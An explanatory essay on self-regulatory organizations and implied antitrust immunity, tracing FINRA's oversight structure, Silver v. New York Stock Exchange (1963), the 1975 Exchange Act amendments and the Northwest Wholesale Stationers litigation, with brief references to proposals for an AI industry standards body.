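# Self-regulatory organizations and implied antitrust immunity, from Silver v. New York Stock Exchange to proposals for an AI standards body

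## Antitrust law, stock exchanges and supervised self-regulation

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body of firms in one trade that writes binding rules for its members and punishes those that break them. Stock exchanges are the oldest American examples. The brokers who belong to an exchange compete for the same customers, but together they decide when trading opens, who may join and which outsiders a member may deal with. For most of the history of American exchanges, they also set the commissions customers paid.

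In almost any other business, agreements of that sort would invite a lawsuit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the founding statute of American antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and its text makes no exception for stock exchanges. Since 1934, however, the Securities Exchange Act (the Exchange Act) has required exchanges to make and enforce rules for their members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Securities law can therefore require a disciplinary act that antitrust law forbids. Congress did not say in 1934 which statute should give way, so the courts have decided case by case. When they let the securities law prevail, lawyers call the result implied antitrust immunity, implied repeal or implied preclusion, which mean much the same.

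### What antitrust law forbids

Read literally, section 1 would outlaw most commerce, because every contract restricts its parties. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. United States* (1918), a case about a grain exchange. Members of the Chicago Board of Trade bid for grain at a daily session known as the Call. From the end of the Call until business opened the next day, a Board rule let them buy grain "to arrive" (grain not yet in Chicago) only at the Call's closing bid. Competitors had agreed on a price for part of every day, but the Court upheld the rule. It asked whether the rule merely regulated competition, and perhaps promoted it, or might suppress it.

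Justice Louis Brandeis wrote, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that a court judging a restraint of trade ordinarily considers the facts peculiar to the business, the condition of the business before and after the restraint, the restraint's history, the evil its makers had in mind, and its actual or probable effect. This inquiry, called the rule of reason, makes for long trials and gives defendants room to explain their conduct.

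Courts condemn some agreements without considering the defendants' reasons or the actual effect on the market. Under this per se rule, a plaintiff need only prove that the agreement existed. Price fixing is the standard example. Another, when the main securities cases began, was the group boycott, in which competitors agree to refuse to deal with someone. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that such refusals had long been in "the forbidden category".

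An exchange's common commission rate is price fixing on its face, and expelling a broker or ordering members to cut off an outsider resembles a boycott. Members cannot defend themselves by saying that the exchange's officials made the decision without them. They promised to obey when they joined, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that "a blanket subscription to possible future restraints does not excuse the restraints".

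Much of the danger comes from private plaintiffs. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation may sue for three times the loss (treble damages) and seek an injunction. A broker who lost $2 million through an unlawful expulsion could collect $6 million, plus legal fees. Every disciplined member, rejected applicant and excluded rival is therefore a potential plaintiff, even if the government does not object to the rule.

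### Why Congress left the exchanges in charge

Before the 1930s, exchanges largely ran their own affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Silver* that courts had treated them as private clubs and given them great latitude in disciplining members. The comparison became less apt as exchanges grew more important to the economy. After the crash of 1929, and after its abuses recurred in the summer of 1933, a House committee concluded that business leaders could not or would not reform the markets on their own. Congress then passed the Exchange Act.

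The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left much of the work of regulation to the exchanges themselves. The Senate committee wanted the exchanges to keep the initiative for ordinary rules, with the SEC stepping in only where they failed to protect investors. The House committee hoped that exchanges with enough power would reform themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC before joining the Supreme Court, described the government's part as keeping "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded but preferably never used.

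The resulting scheme required each exchange to register with the SEC and submit its rules. The rules had to be adequate to ensure fair dealing and include penalties, up to expulsion, for members who violated "just and equitable principles of trade". The SEC could order changes to exchange rules on listed subjects, including trading hours and commission rates. But it could not review how an exchange applied a rule in a particular case, so someone whom an exchange had treated unfairly could not appeal to the agency.

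Dealers also traded securities outside the exchanges, "over the counter", by wire and telephone among firms across the country. This market had no central trading place, so no exchange kept order in it. In the Maloney Act of 1938, Congress let these dealers form associations and register them with the SEC. The Senate committee behind the bill objected to the expense and bureaucracy of having the SEC police thousands of small firms directly. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Congress provided for appeals from the disciplinary decisions of associations, though not from those of exchanges. The SEC could review the NASD's decisions, and a court could then review the SEC's.

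### How a supervised SRO works today

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) succeeded the NASD in 2007. It is a private nonprofit organization and the main SRO for American brokerage firms. The SEC sets broad policy and oversees FINRA, which supervises the firms day to day.

Firms have little choice about joining. Section 15 of the Exchange Act (*Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*) bars a registered broker or dealer from trading most securities unless it belongs to a registered association or does all its securities business on an exchange where it is a member, though the SEC can grant exemptions. FINRA (2026) counted 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, down from 4,455 in 2011. It also counted 639,723 registered representatives, the individuals it licenses to do securities business with the public. The 155 firms with 500 or more representatives account for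 about 83 percent of all registrations.

Because membership is a condition of doing business, Congress limits how the association may use its power. Under section 15A of the Exchange Act, which derives from the Maloney Act, FINRA must generally admit any registered broker or dealer, though it may reject those with certain disqualifying records. Its rules may not fix commissions or minimum profits, or burden competition more than the purposes of the Exchange Act require. Yet the same section lets an association forbid its members to give nonmember brokers better terms than they give the general public, although competitors who made such an agreement privately would risk a boycott suit.

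Member firms pay for the system and help run it. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1,224 million against operating revenues of $1,623 million; most of the difference goes to technology projects, one-time costs and reserves. About two thirds of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's income, trading volume and number of representatives. FINRA budgets no revenue from fines so that it does not depend on them to balance its books.

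FINRA's board of governors has 22 seats, with 10 reserved for the industry, 11 for the public and one for the chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors by size class, with three seats for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large firms. Public governors outnumber industry governors by one, but they hold only half the seats, so they cannot carry a vote of the full board alone.

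FINRA must file a proposed rule with the SEC before enforcing it. The procedure is set out in section 19 of the Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. Congress rewrote the section in 1975, partly in answer to *Silver*. FINRA's filing must state the rule's basis and purpose, and the SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 with an extension, the SEC must approve the rule, disapprove it or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. Those proceedings must end within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. The SEC must approve the rule if it finds it consistent with the Exchange Act and must otherwise disapprove it.

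Two features of this procedure weaken the SEC's control. If the SEC misses a deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some changes, including new fees and interpretations of existing rules, also take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC has 60 days to suspend them and start a full review. But the SEC can also rewrite an SRO's rules on its own initiative, deleting or adding provisions after public notice and comment. The government thus has extensive formal power over the content of the rules, but some of the later cases depend on how closely officials actually examined a particular rule.

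FINRA also has a legal duty to enforce the rules. According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), FINRA staff carried out 970 routine examinations of member firms in 2025, selected by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause. That year FINRA barred 187 people and suspended 235, but suspended only four firms and expelled one. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

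Someone whom FINRA penalizes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Section 19 governs the appeal to the SEC. FINRA must promptly notify the SEC of every final sanction, every refusal of membership and every limit it places on anyone's access to its services or those of its members. The person affected then has 30 days to ask for review, and the SEC can also review a case on its own initiative. The penalty stays in force during the review unless the SEC orders otherwise.

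When the SEC reviews a FINRA disciplinary case, it decides whether the member did what FINRA found, whether that broke the rules, and whether FINRA applied the rules consistently with the purposes of the Exchange Act. It may reduce or cancel a sanction that is excessive or burdens competition unnecessarily. The SEC applies a similar test when FINRA refuses membership or access, and must set the refusal aside if it finds an unnecessary burden on competition. The SEC therefore has to consider, in individual cases, a question close to the one an antitrust court would ask. It had no such power of review over exchanges under the 1934 scheme.

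The SEC can also discipline FINRA. If FINRA breaks the law or its own rules, or fails without good reason to enforce them, the SEC may censure it, restrict its activities, suspend or revoke its registration, or remove individual officers and directors.

Congress has also set up supervised SROs in other fields. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists futures trading, electric grid reliability and horse racing. There is a separate dispute over how much control the Constitution requires the supervising agency to keep over such bodies.

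### Exemption, immunity and a win on the merits

An SRO can defeat an antitrust suit in several ways, which accounts of the subject often fail to distinguish. The most straightforward is an express exemption, a provision in which Congress states that antitrust law does not apply to certain conduct. Congress has written such provisions for farmers' cooperatives and, within limits, for insurance. The parties in court then argue about the wording. When the Court decided Silver in 1963, the Exchange Act contained no express exemption for exchanges.

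A defendant seeks implied immunity when Congress has not said whether antitrust law applies, arguing that the regulatory statute cannot work if antitrust courts also judge the conduct. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* (1975), for instance, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune because the SEC had statutory power over commission rates and was using it. Without immunity, fixing the commissions would have been illegal per se. A court that finds immunity does not decide whether the conduct harmed competition, so an antitrust claim fails even when investors may well have overpaid.

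Winning on the merits differs from immunity because antitrust law still applies in full, and the defendant must persuade the court that it did nothing the law forbids. The Chicago Board of Trade won this way in 1918. The Court upheld the Board's Call rule on the facts of its market, but did not give the Board a general license to set prices.

The distinction matters most for a private body with no regulatory statute behind it. A court has no basis for implying immunity for such a body, however good its rules are. The body can still win on the merits, but it has to defend each rule that someone challenges and risks treble damages if it loses.

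### The presumption against implied repeal

Courts presume that a regulatory statute does not implicitly repeal the antitrust laws. For this presumption, they usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The second and third largest of the 42 commercial banks in the Philadelphia area had agreed to merge, and the federal banking regulator had approved, but the Justice Department sued. The banks argued that Congress had entrusted bank mergers to the banking agencies. The Court disagreed, holding that the regulator's approval of the merger did not displace antitrust law. It said courts should find an implied repeal only where there was a "plain repugnancy" between the antitrust and regulatory provisions. Later opinions describe the standard as clear incompatibility.

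In *Silver*, decided four weeks earlier, the Court had likewise held that antitrust law yields only where necessary for the Exchange Act to work, and then only as far as necessary. Justice Potter Stewart restated the point in his concurrence in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc.*, writing that an agency's jurisdiction over a defendant has never been enough by itself to confer antitrust immunity. In the NASD case of the same year, the Court again put the burden on the party claiming immunity, requiring "a convincing showing of clear repugnancy".

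The presumption against implied immunity puts an SRO in a difficult position. An exchange has to make rules, many of which restrain trade, and it may not learn which ones went too far until a court rules on them. In *Silver*, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that this left the exchange "without guidance and without warning". It answered that somebody had to check whether an exchange was using its rules to injure competitors, and that no agency could do so in individual cases under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The justices said that "a different case would arise" for the NASD, whose disciplinary decisions the SEC could review, and they left that case undecided.

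## Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963): a penalty without notice or hearing

Harold Silver's Municipal Securities Company, which opened in Dallas, Texas, in 1955, dealt almost entirely in municipal bonds. It had 16 employees by February 1959, and its transactions in 1958 came to $54.6 million. That year Silver set up a second firm, Municipal Securities Company, Inc., to trade corporate stocks over the counter. It had seven employees and was soon trading about $1 million of securities a month. Both firms had registered with the SEC and belonged to the NASD, but neither was a member of the New York Stock Exchange. The 1961 opinion of District Judge Frederick van Pelt Bryan, who first heard the case, is the fullest account of what the Exchange did to them.

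### The private wires

Over-the-counter dealers got prices from each other fastest by private wire, a direct telephone line between two firms' trading desks that a trader opened by flipping a switch instead of dialing. By February 1959 Silver's firms had 13 of these wires to Exchange members, plus a direct telegraph link to a member firm in New York. The member firms paid for the newer firm's wires and kept all the commissions on orders for listed stocks that Silver sent them. The Exchange supplied the newer firm with its stock ticker, a continuous report of prices on the trading floor.

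The Exchange's rules required members to get its consent before connecting a wire to any nonmember, and let it order the wire removed at any time. In the summer of 1958 the Exchange gave "temporary approval" for the newer firm's wires while it investigated the applicant. On February 12, 1959, it withdrew that approval and told the members to disconnect the wires. A member that disobeyed risked expulsion. Nobody at the Exchange warned Silver, who learned of the decision the next morning when the New York firm telephoned him. By March 2 all 11 member firms had complied.

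Silver called the Exchange at once, then traveled to New York, where an official told him it was firm policy not to give reasons. On February 26 he wrote to the Exchange's president, Keith Funston, asking for the reasons, a chance to answer any charges, and temporary restoration of the services. Funston replied that he had personally reviewed the investigation and felt the Exchange had acted properly. He added that he was sure Silver could understand "our position in declining to furnish such details". Several member firms and banks, including Chase Manhattan, wrote to vouch for Silver's business, without effect.

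Silver sued in April 1959. He alleged, in the U.S. Supreme Court's later summary, that his firms could not get quotations quickly, that other traders found them inconvenient to call, and that the Exchange's disapproval carried a stigma. The newer firm soon ceased to operate, and the bond business survived on a much smaller scale. Silver died while the case was on appeal, and his widow, Evelyn, took his place as plaintiff.

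The Exchange's reasons came out only in the lawsuit, and even then not all of them did. In 1955 Silver and his wife had begun selling shares in a machinery company about two months after acquiring them, although they had stated in writing that they had no present intention to sell. The newer firm's application had left two companies off a ten-year list of Silver's business connections. In 1953 the Defense Department had suspended the couple's security clearances. The Exchange also had a confidential file on the Silvers. Its lawyer described the file as "scurrilous" and offered to show it to the judge but not to the plaintiffs. Judge Bryan refused to look at it on those terms.

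He was unimpressed by the rest. The SEC had known about the share sales and accepted them, and nothing indicated that the omissions from the list were deliberate or important. The Exchange also relied on the Defense Department's suspensions, which the Department had imposed by much the same procedure as the Exchange's own. The Department had since erased them from its records, because the Supreme Court had held in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) that the clearance program had no authority to act against people without letting them confront and cross-examine their accusers.

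### Opposite answers in the lower courts

Judge Bryan ruled for Silver on the wires. In his view, Congress had given exchanges authority over trading in listed securities and over their members' ethics, but not over whom members could deal with in the over-the-counter market. He therefore held that the Exchange Act offered no defense and that an agreement to cut Silver off was a boycott, illegal per se. He added that the Exchange would also have lost under the rule of reason, because it had acted arbitrarily. He issued a permanent injunction and left the amount of damages for trial. He also left the ticker claim for trial, because the Exchange supplied the ticker directly and its members had no say in who received it, so there might have been no agreement among competitors.

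In April 1962 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Hays, writing for the majority, pointed out that the Exchange Act required exchanges to discipline their members and drew no line between listed and unlisted securities. He held that an exchange acting within that general authority was exempt from the Sherman Act even if its decision was wrong or unreasonable. He thought the fear of antitrust suits would otherwise make exchanges reluctant to discipline anyone. This exemption was close to the immunity that protects judges from suits over their rulings, and Hays cited a judicial immunity case.

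The Second Circuit still left Silver a remedy. Hays wrote that courts must be able to review such an exercise of power under some other body of law, and that the Exchange's procedure "may well be characterized as arbitrary". He sent the case back so that the parties could argue it on that basis. Judge Waterman dissented. He noted that Congress, in the Maloney Act of 1938, had expressly made the provisions on dealers' associations prevail over conflicting laws. Since Congress knew how to write such a clause, he saw little reason to infer one for exchanges. He also doubted that Congress meant the SEC, which had no expertise in antitrust, to oversee antitrust enforcement.

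### From boycott to justification

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Silver on May 20, 1963. Justice Arthur Goldberg, writing for six justices, rejected the reasoning of both lower courts. He first considered the case as if there were no Exchange Act. Members of the Exchange would then have broken the Sherman Act through a group boycott, because they had jointly withheld something their competitor needed. The Exchange pointed out that its members were still willing to trade with Silver by other means, but Goldberg thought this made no difference. A dealer tries to buy at the lowest quoted price and sell at the highest, so one who hears the quotations late is at a disadvantage in every trade.

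The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with Judge Bryan's view that the rule on wires had nothing to do with the Exchange's statutory duties. Exchange members did more than half of all over-the-counter business by dollar volume in fiscal 1961, and this trading constantly brought them into contact with nonmembers. A nonmember might have too little capital to pay its debts, or it might be a "boiler shop", a small outfit that used high-pressure telephone calls to sell people too much stock, often of poor quality. A member who dealt with such firms could lose its own money or its customers', and the scandal could damage confidence in the whole Exchange. Rules about wires to nonmembers were therefore part of an exchange's duty under the Act to police its members and protect investors, and enforcing them was bound to hurt nonmembers sometimes.

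That had been enough for the Second Circuit. The U.S. Supreme Court went on to ask how much of antitrust law the Exchange Act had displaced. Because the Act contained no express antitrust exemption, the Exchange had to overcome the presumption against implied repeal. Goldberg wrote that a court should find a repeal only if the Exchange Act cannot work without it, "and even then only to the minimum extent necessary", a test that later cases have quoted.

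The test has two parts. A defendant must show that exchanges could not do their job if every refusal to deal were illegal, which the Court in effect accepted in *Silver*, and that the particular refusal needs protection. An exchange may need the power to cut off a dishonest dealer without needing the power to cut off any dealer for undisclosed reasons. Authority over a subject, which decided the case in the Second Circuit, therefore satisfies only the first part. Goldberg described the aim as reconciling the two statutes, whereas each lower court had let one override the other.

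In 1967 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the Exchange's fixed commissions, which the Seventh Circuit had found immune in a two-page opinion that relied on the SEC's power to change them. In a dissent reproduced by FindLaw, Chief Justice Earl Warren, who had been in the *Silver* majority, called this a "blunderbuss approach" that fell far short of the close analysis *Silver* required. A dissent from a refusal to hear a case is not binding, but it is good evidence of how one member of the majority understood the standard.

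### The missing check

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that an antitrust judgment for Silver could not contradict an SEC decision about him, because the SEC had no power to review individual cases. The lack of SEC review also meant that, without antitrust suits, nothing in the regulatory scheme would stop an exchange from using a legitimate rule to injure a competitor for no legitimate reason. Some form of review was therefore compatible with the Exchange Act, and Goldberg found the antitrust laws "peculiarly appropriate as a check" because they exist to protect a business from the group action of others.

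Someone harmed by an exchange rule had some way to complain to the SEC about the rule itself. Reardon (1964), in *Antitrust—Clayton Act—Stock Exchange Held Liable under Antitrust Laws*, quotes the government's brief in the case, which said that the SEC would ordinarily consider such a complaint if the allegations were substantial. But the complaint could at best have led to a change in the rule on wires, and could not have reversed the decision about Silver.

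Exchanges still had to guess what an antitrust court would tolerate, but Goldberg thought the rule of reason was flexible enough to give them "breathing space". This is a little hard to reconcile with his statement that the boycott would have been illegal per se. The two are consistent if the per se rule applies when an exchange has no justification under the Exchange Act, while a court will consider the reasons of an exchange that can point to the Act's purposes, as it would not for an ordinary boycotter. On that reading, the case depended on whether the Exchange had done enough to have its reasons considered.

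The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Exchange had not justified its conduct under the Securities Exchange Act, because it had acted in "totally unjustifiable circumstances". Silver had promptly and repeatedly asked for the charges against him and a chance to answer them, and the Exchange gave him neither. Since the Act displaced antitrust law only as far as its purposes required, the Exchange had to show that those purposes required secrecy. Justice Goldberg found none that did. The Act was meant to protect investors and promote fair dealing, and unexplained punishments by a powerful exchange were likely to undermine public confidence in it.

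### What a hearing has to do with competition

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that exchanges may exclude people for some reasons but not for others, and that fair procedure helps to distinguish permitted exclusions from forbidden ones. The connection between hearings and antitrust law is otherwise not obvious, since explaining an exclusion to its victims doesn't stop a group from being a cartel.

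Exchange members who want to get rid of a rival may look for a rule to invoke. If they must state a charge, they need one that will stand up, which discourages unsupported accusations and makes it harder to pass off a commercial motive as concern for investors. The accused can also correct mistakes. Much of what an exchange knows about a nonmember comes from one side only, and Goldberg expected that the nonmember's explanation would often answer it. Silver's case partly supports him. The sale of the machinery shares looked like a broken promise, but the SEC had accepted it, and Judge Bryan thought Silver could easily have cleared the matter up.

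The procedure also produces a record of what the exchange believed at the time and why, which an antitrust court needs to decide whether an exclusion served the purposes of the Exchange Act. An exchange that never states its reasons can come up with better ones after someone sues. In Silver's case, the Exchange withheld part of its evidence from the plaintiffs even in court, so neither they nor the judge learned what the confidential file contained.

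None of this shows that the Exchange wanted to suppress competition. Its members competed with Silver for over-the-counter business, but no court found that they cut his wires for that reason. The procedural requirement is a precaution that applies whether or not the exchange had a bad motive.

The Exchange feared that disclosing its sources would expose it and its informants to defamation suits. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that defamation law already gives such communications some protection, and that the hearing could be held in private unless the nonmember wanted otherwise. The Exchange also objected to the delay a hearing would cause, but its own constitution already guaranteed notice and a hearing to members accused of breaking its rules, and misconduct by members was presumably just as urgent. If the conduct also violated federal securities law, the SEC could seek a court order to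 stop it. Goldberg did not expect many suits over past decisions, since courts could turn away people who had not protested in time.

### A defense that the Exchange failed to earn

*Silver* is an antitrust case, though it is easy to misread as one about due process. The Constitution's due process clauses restrain government, and the Court did not hold that the Exchange was part of the government. Goldberg wrote that the antitrust laws did not themselves impose the duty to give notice and a hearing. But by refusing them, the Exchange had exceeded its authority under the Exchange Act, and so had not reached "the threshold of justification" for conduct that would otherwise be illegal. Silver won because this left the Exchange with no defense for the boycott it had organized.

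The opinion is not entirely consistent on this point. In two footnotes, Goldberg described the safeguards as required by the antitrust laws in such cases. The version in the main text fits the rest of his reasoning better, because a company acting alone can refuse to deal with someone without holding a hearing and still comply with antitrust law. The Court created a form of what the article *Privatizing Due Process* calls "private due process", a category that includes both procedures courts attach to general federal statutes and state-law rules of fair procedure.

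Under the ruling, exchanges also could not secure a general immunity by holding hearings. The U.S. Supreme Court said that particular acts of self-regulation "may be regarded as justified" if they fall within the scope and purposes of the Act. If the Exchange had given Silver a hearing and still disconnected him, a court would have had to decide whether its reasons were good enough. Goldberg expressly declined to say whether the standard would be arbitrariness, good faith, reasonableness or something else. After *Silver*, an exchange therefore knew that it would lose if it refused a timely request for a hearing, but not what it had to prove if it granted one. The Court later narrowed the rule against refusing hearings in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985).

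The Second Circuit applied *Silver* in *Cowen v. New York Stock Exchange* (1967). Cowen alleged that the Exchange had forced his employer, a member firm, to dismiss him. But the firm had told him the precise charges, and he conceded that they were true. The court saw no need for a hearing and held that his dismissal was justified under the Exchange Act, so the antitrust claim failed. It treated a hearing as a way to find out whether an exclusion was legitimate, which was unnecessary when nobody disputed the facts.

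### Clark's concurrence and Stewart's dissent

Justice Tom Clark concurred only in the result, adopting Judge Bryan's opinion and Judge Waterman's dissent in a single sentence. Bryan had held that the Exchange had no statutory authority over whom its members dealt with in the over-the-counter market, so on his view even the most careful hearing would not have protected it from antitrust liability. The majority rejected Bryan's view of the Exchange's authority.

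Justice Potter Stewart dissented, joined by Justice John Marshall Harlan. He accepted most of Goldberg's argument: the boycott would ordinarily be illegal, the wire rule was within the purposes of the Exchange Act, and the Act contained no express exemption. He objected that in the last five pages of the opinion the subject "seems suddenly to change" from antitrust to notice and hearings, which the parties had neither briefed nor argued. He wrote that an antitrust violation does not depend on whether the defendants behaved arbitrarily. The Court had already held, in a boycott case against a dress designers' guild, that the reasonableness of the defendants' methods was irrelevant.

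Stewart illustrated the danger with an exchange that cuts off a broker who has been swindling the public, but fails to give him a hearing. As he read the majority, the broker could sue for treble damages, and the exchange could not defend itself by proving the fraud, even with absolute certainty. Stewart would have protected any action that an exchange took in good faith to carry out its statutory duty. Exchanges would still have been liable for conspiring with outsiders or trying to monopolize, and individual members for using the exchange's machinery to suppress competition. He did not think the Exchange had already met this test, and would have sent the case back to the trial court to determine whether it had.

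Contemporaries shared some of his doubts. Nerenberg (1964), an SEC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, said in *Applicability of the Antitrust Laws to the Securities Field* that by deciding the case on procedural grounds the Court had "finessed the broader question" of how antitrust principles apply to the securities business. Reardon objected mainly to the penalty, arguing that treble damages were too severe and should not have been available. Silver could instead have obtained an injunction, ordinary damages for the lack of fair procedure, or damages for interference with his contracts, which he had claimed in the same suit.

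The charge that the majority turned an antitrust case into one about hearings fairly describes what decided the case. The justices never considered whether Silver was trustworthy or whether the Exchange had harmed competition beyond his own firms. Stewart also noted that nearly every act of exchange discipline involves an actual or threatened refusal to deal. If each one is presumptively an illegal boycott, courts can decide many cases on the adequacy of the procedure without considering the exchange's reasons.

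But the charge is weaker as an objection to the logic. Stewart agreed that there had been a boycott, and the Exchange itself raised the Exchange Act as a defense, so the Court had to decide what the Act protected. The dress designers' case gives Stewart little support. The guild's fairness could not matter there because it had no regulatory statute to invoke, whereas the Exchange claimed a special authority and could reasonably be held to its terms. Stewart's own test would also have required a court to find out why the Exchange had acted. That is difficult when the defendant keeps its reasons secret, although the pretrial proceedings in Silver's case did uncover most of them.

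Stewart's example of the swindler remains a problem. The majority replied in a footnote that no later inquiry can reliably establish what would have happened at a hearing that never took place. This is persuasive for disputed cases like Silver's, but less so for Stewart's example, where he assumed the proof was certain. An exchange can avoid the problem by granting a hearing on request, and the plaintiff still has to prove his losses. *Cowen* removed another part of the difficulty, for people who know the charges and admit them. A guilty man who denies everything and gets no hearing could still win under *Silver*. The majority accepted that result to give exchanges a strong reason to hold hearings. One can think this goes too far and still accept that the Court treated *Silver* as an antitrust case.

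Stewart's worry about emergencies also has some merit. The majority was confident that an exchange could hold a hearing quickly enough to protect investors, but it did not say clearly whether the exchange could disconnect a dangerous dealer first and hear him afterward. The SEC could help only if the dealer had broken federal securities law or the agency's own rules, and exchanges were supposed to enforce ethical standards that went beyond both.

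### The case that the Court left open

The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning depended heavily on the lack of SEC review, so it set the NASD's situation aside in footnote 12. There it left open the question of exemption wherever the SEC can examine a particular ruling and a court can then review the result. Later in the opinion, Goldberg stated the condition more broadly, as review through any "vehicle other than the antitrust laws".

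SEC review would weaken two of the Court's reasons for applying antitrust law, because an antitrust court and the SEC could then reach opposite conclusions about the same penalty, and a person in Silver's position would have another place to challenge it. But the footnote did not promise immunity to a supervised body. A court would still have to ask whether immunity was necessary and how far it should extend, and it might also ask whether the agency had considered competition at all. *Gordon* (1975) addressed part of this question.

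The SEC had shown that it could consider competition, but according to Nerenberg it had weighed the anticompetitive effects of an exchange rule only once, in a proceeding that ended in 1941. The New York Stock Exchange had threatened to discipline members who acted as dealers on other exchanges in stocks also listed in New York. The SEC drew on the policy of the antitrust laws to find that the rule was an unreasonable restraint on commerce, and it rewrote the Exchange's constitution to allow the practice. This answers some of Judge Waterman's doubts about the agency's competence, though one case in nearly thirty years is limited evidence.

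Soon after the decision, the SEC (1963) published its own reading of it in a report to Congress, the *Special Study of Securities Markets*. The study called the absence of SEC review "crucial" to the result. It also said *Silver* posed "a grave threat to the scope and vitality of self-regulation", because exchanges might now face treble damages for discipline they had imposed in good faith. The study still favored review of exchanges, but by the SEC, because an agency responsible for the whole securities business could weigh competition against the other interests at stake, with the courts and Congress overseeing its work.

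The study reported that the SEC was not yet doing much to justify that role. Exchanges reported disciplinary cases by letter afterward, and some smaller exchanges named the rule a member had broken without giving the facts. The SEC had no program for regularly reviewing existing rules. Under an arrangement that Keith Funston had confirmed in 1956, the New York Stock Exchange usually gave SEC staff two weeks' notice before announcing an important rule change, but it could ignore their suggestions.

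The SEC's study suggested that the reasoning in *Silver* applied to exchange rules as well as individual penalties. An exchange that adopted a restrictive rule without SEC review might face antitrust liability, while review might protect it. If so, the study argued, the agency owed the public "active and informed scrutiny" of each rule and could not treat its silence as approval. The study recommended that exchanges submit every proposed rule to the SEC before it took effect, as the NASD already had to do.

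## Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985): what became of the hearing requirement

The New York Stock Exchange lost *Silver* because it refused a hearing, at a time when antitrust suits were the only check on how exchanges treated particular people. Congress added SEC review in 1975. Ten years later, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not require a private body to hold hearings if it does not operate under a regulatory statute.

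### Congress writes the hearing into the Exchange Act

Justice Stewart, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Silver*, recounted that the 1934 Act required the SEC to study how exchanges disciplined their members and to report on the need for legislation. In January 1935 the SEC recommended reforms but advised Congress to let the exchanges adopt them voluntarily. Later that year it reported that the New York Stock Exchange and many others had adopted them. In 1941 it asked for authority over the exchanges' disciplinary rules, but Congress did not act on the request. This history concerned the discipline of members, and Silver was not a member.

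The Securities Acts Amendments, which became law in June 1975, covered both. An exchange or dealers' association that wants to discipline a member must now bring specific charges, let the member answer them and keep a record. If it imposes a penalty, it must state what the member did, which rule the conduct broke and why the penalty is appropriate. Similar duties apply when it denies someone membership or limits anyone's access to services it or its members offer.

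That language covers Silver's private wires, which were a service of the member firms. Under the amended Act, the Exchange would have had to give him its grounds, hear his reply and report its decision to the SEC. Silver could then have asked the SEC to review the decision and, if he lost, gone to a federal court of appeals. The SEC would have had to restore the wires if it found that their removal burdened competition more than the purposes of the Act required. In 1963 the Court had found nothing in the regulatory scheme that provided for such review.

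The amendments also dealt with the emergencies that had worried Stewart. An exchange may immediately suspend a member whose financial or operating difficulties endanger investors. It may also cut off an unqualified outsider whose continued access would endanger them. The exchange must offer a prompt hearing afterward, and the SEC can lift the suspension or cutoff in the meantime.

Congress did not add a general antitrust exemption. But if an exchange refuses to hear a trader, the trader now has a remedy under the Exchange Act without having to prove a boycott.

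### The expulsion of Pacific Stationery

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest. It bought in bulk, ran a warehouse and charged members and nonmembers the same prices. At the end of each year it returned its profits to members in proportion to their purchases. These rebates had been 11 to 14 percent, so members effectively paid noticeably less than nonmembers.

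Pacific Stationery & Printing, a Portland firm that sold at both retail and wholesale, had belonged to the cooperative since 1958. In 1974 the cooperative prohibited members from doing both, but a clause protecting existing members let Pacific stay. A controlling share of Pacific's stock changed hands in 1977, and the new owners did not officially tell the cooperative's directors, apparently in breach of a bylaw. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without notice, explanation or a hearing. Pacific believed the members were punishing it for its wholesale business, while the cooperative blamed the unreported change of ownership. The minutes of the directors' meeting did not make the reason clear.

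Pacific sued in 1980, arguing that its expulsion without procedural protections was a group boycott and illegal per se. The trial judge applied the rule of reason, found no evidence of harm to competition, and ruled for the cooperative without a trial.

The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Ferguson (1983) wrote for the majority in *Pacific Stationery & Printing Co. v. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc.* and treated the expulsion as a boycott that *Silver* might excuse. He found the necessary statute in the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricts price discrimination between buyers. Its Section 4 lets cooperatives pay rebates to their members, and Ferguson took this as a sign that Congress wanted cooperatives to regulate themselves. He then applied a test that a California trial court had drawn from *Silver* in a 1971 basketball case, *Denver Rockets v. All-Pro Management*.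 A self-regulating body escapes the per se rule under this test only if its action serves the policy behind its mandate, goes no further than necessary and comes with procedural safeguards. Northwest had provided no safeguards, so the majority applied the per se rule.

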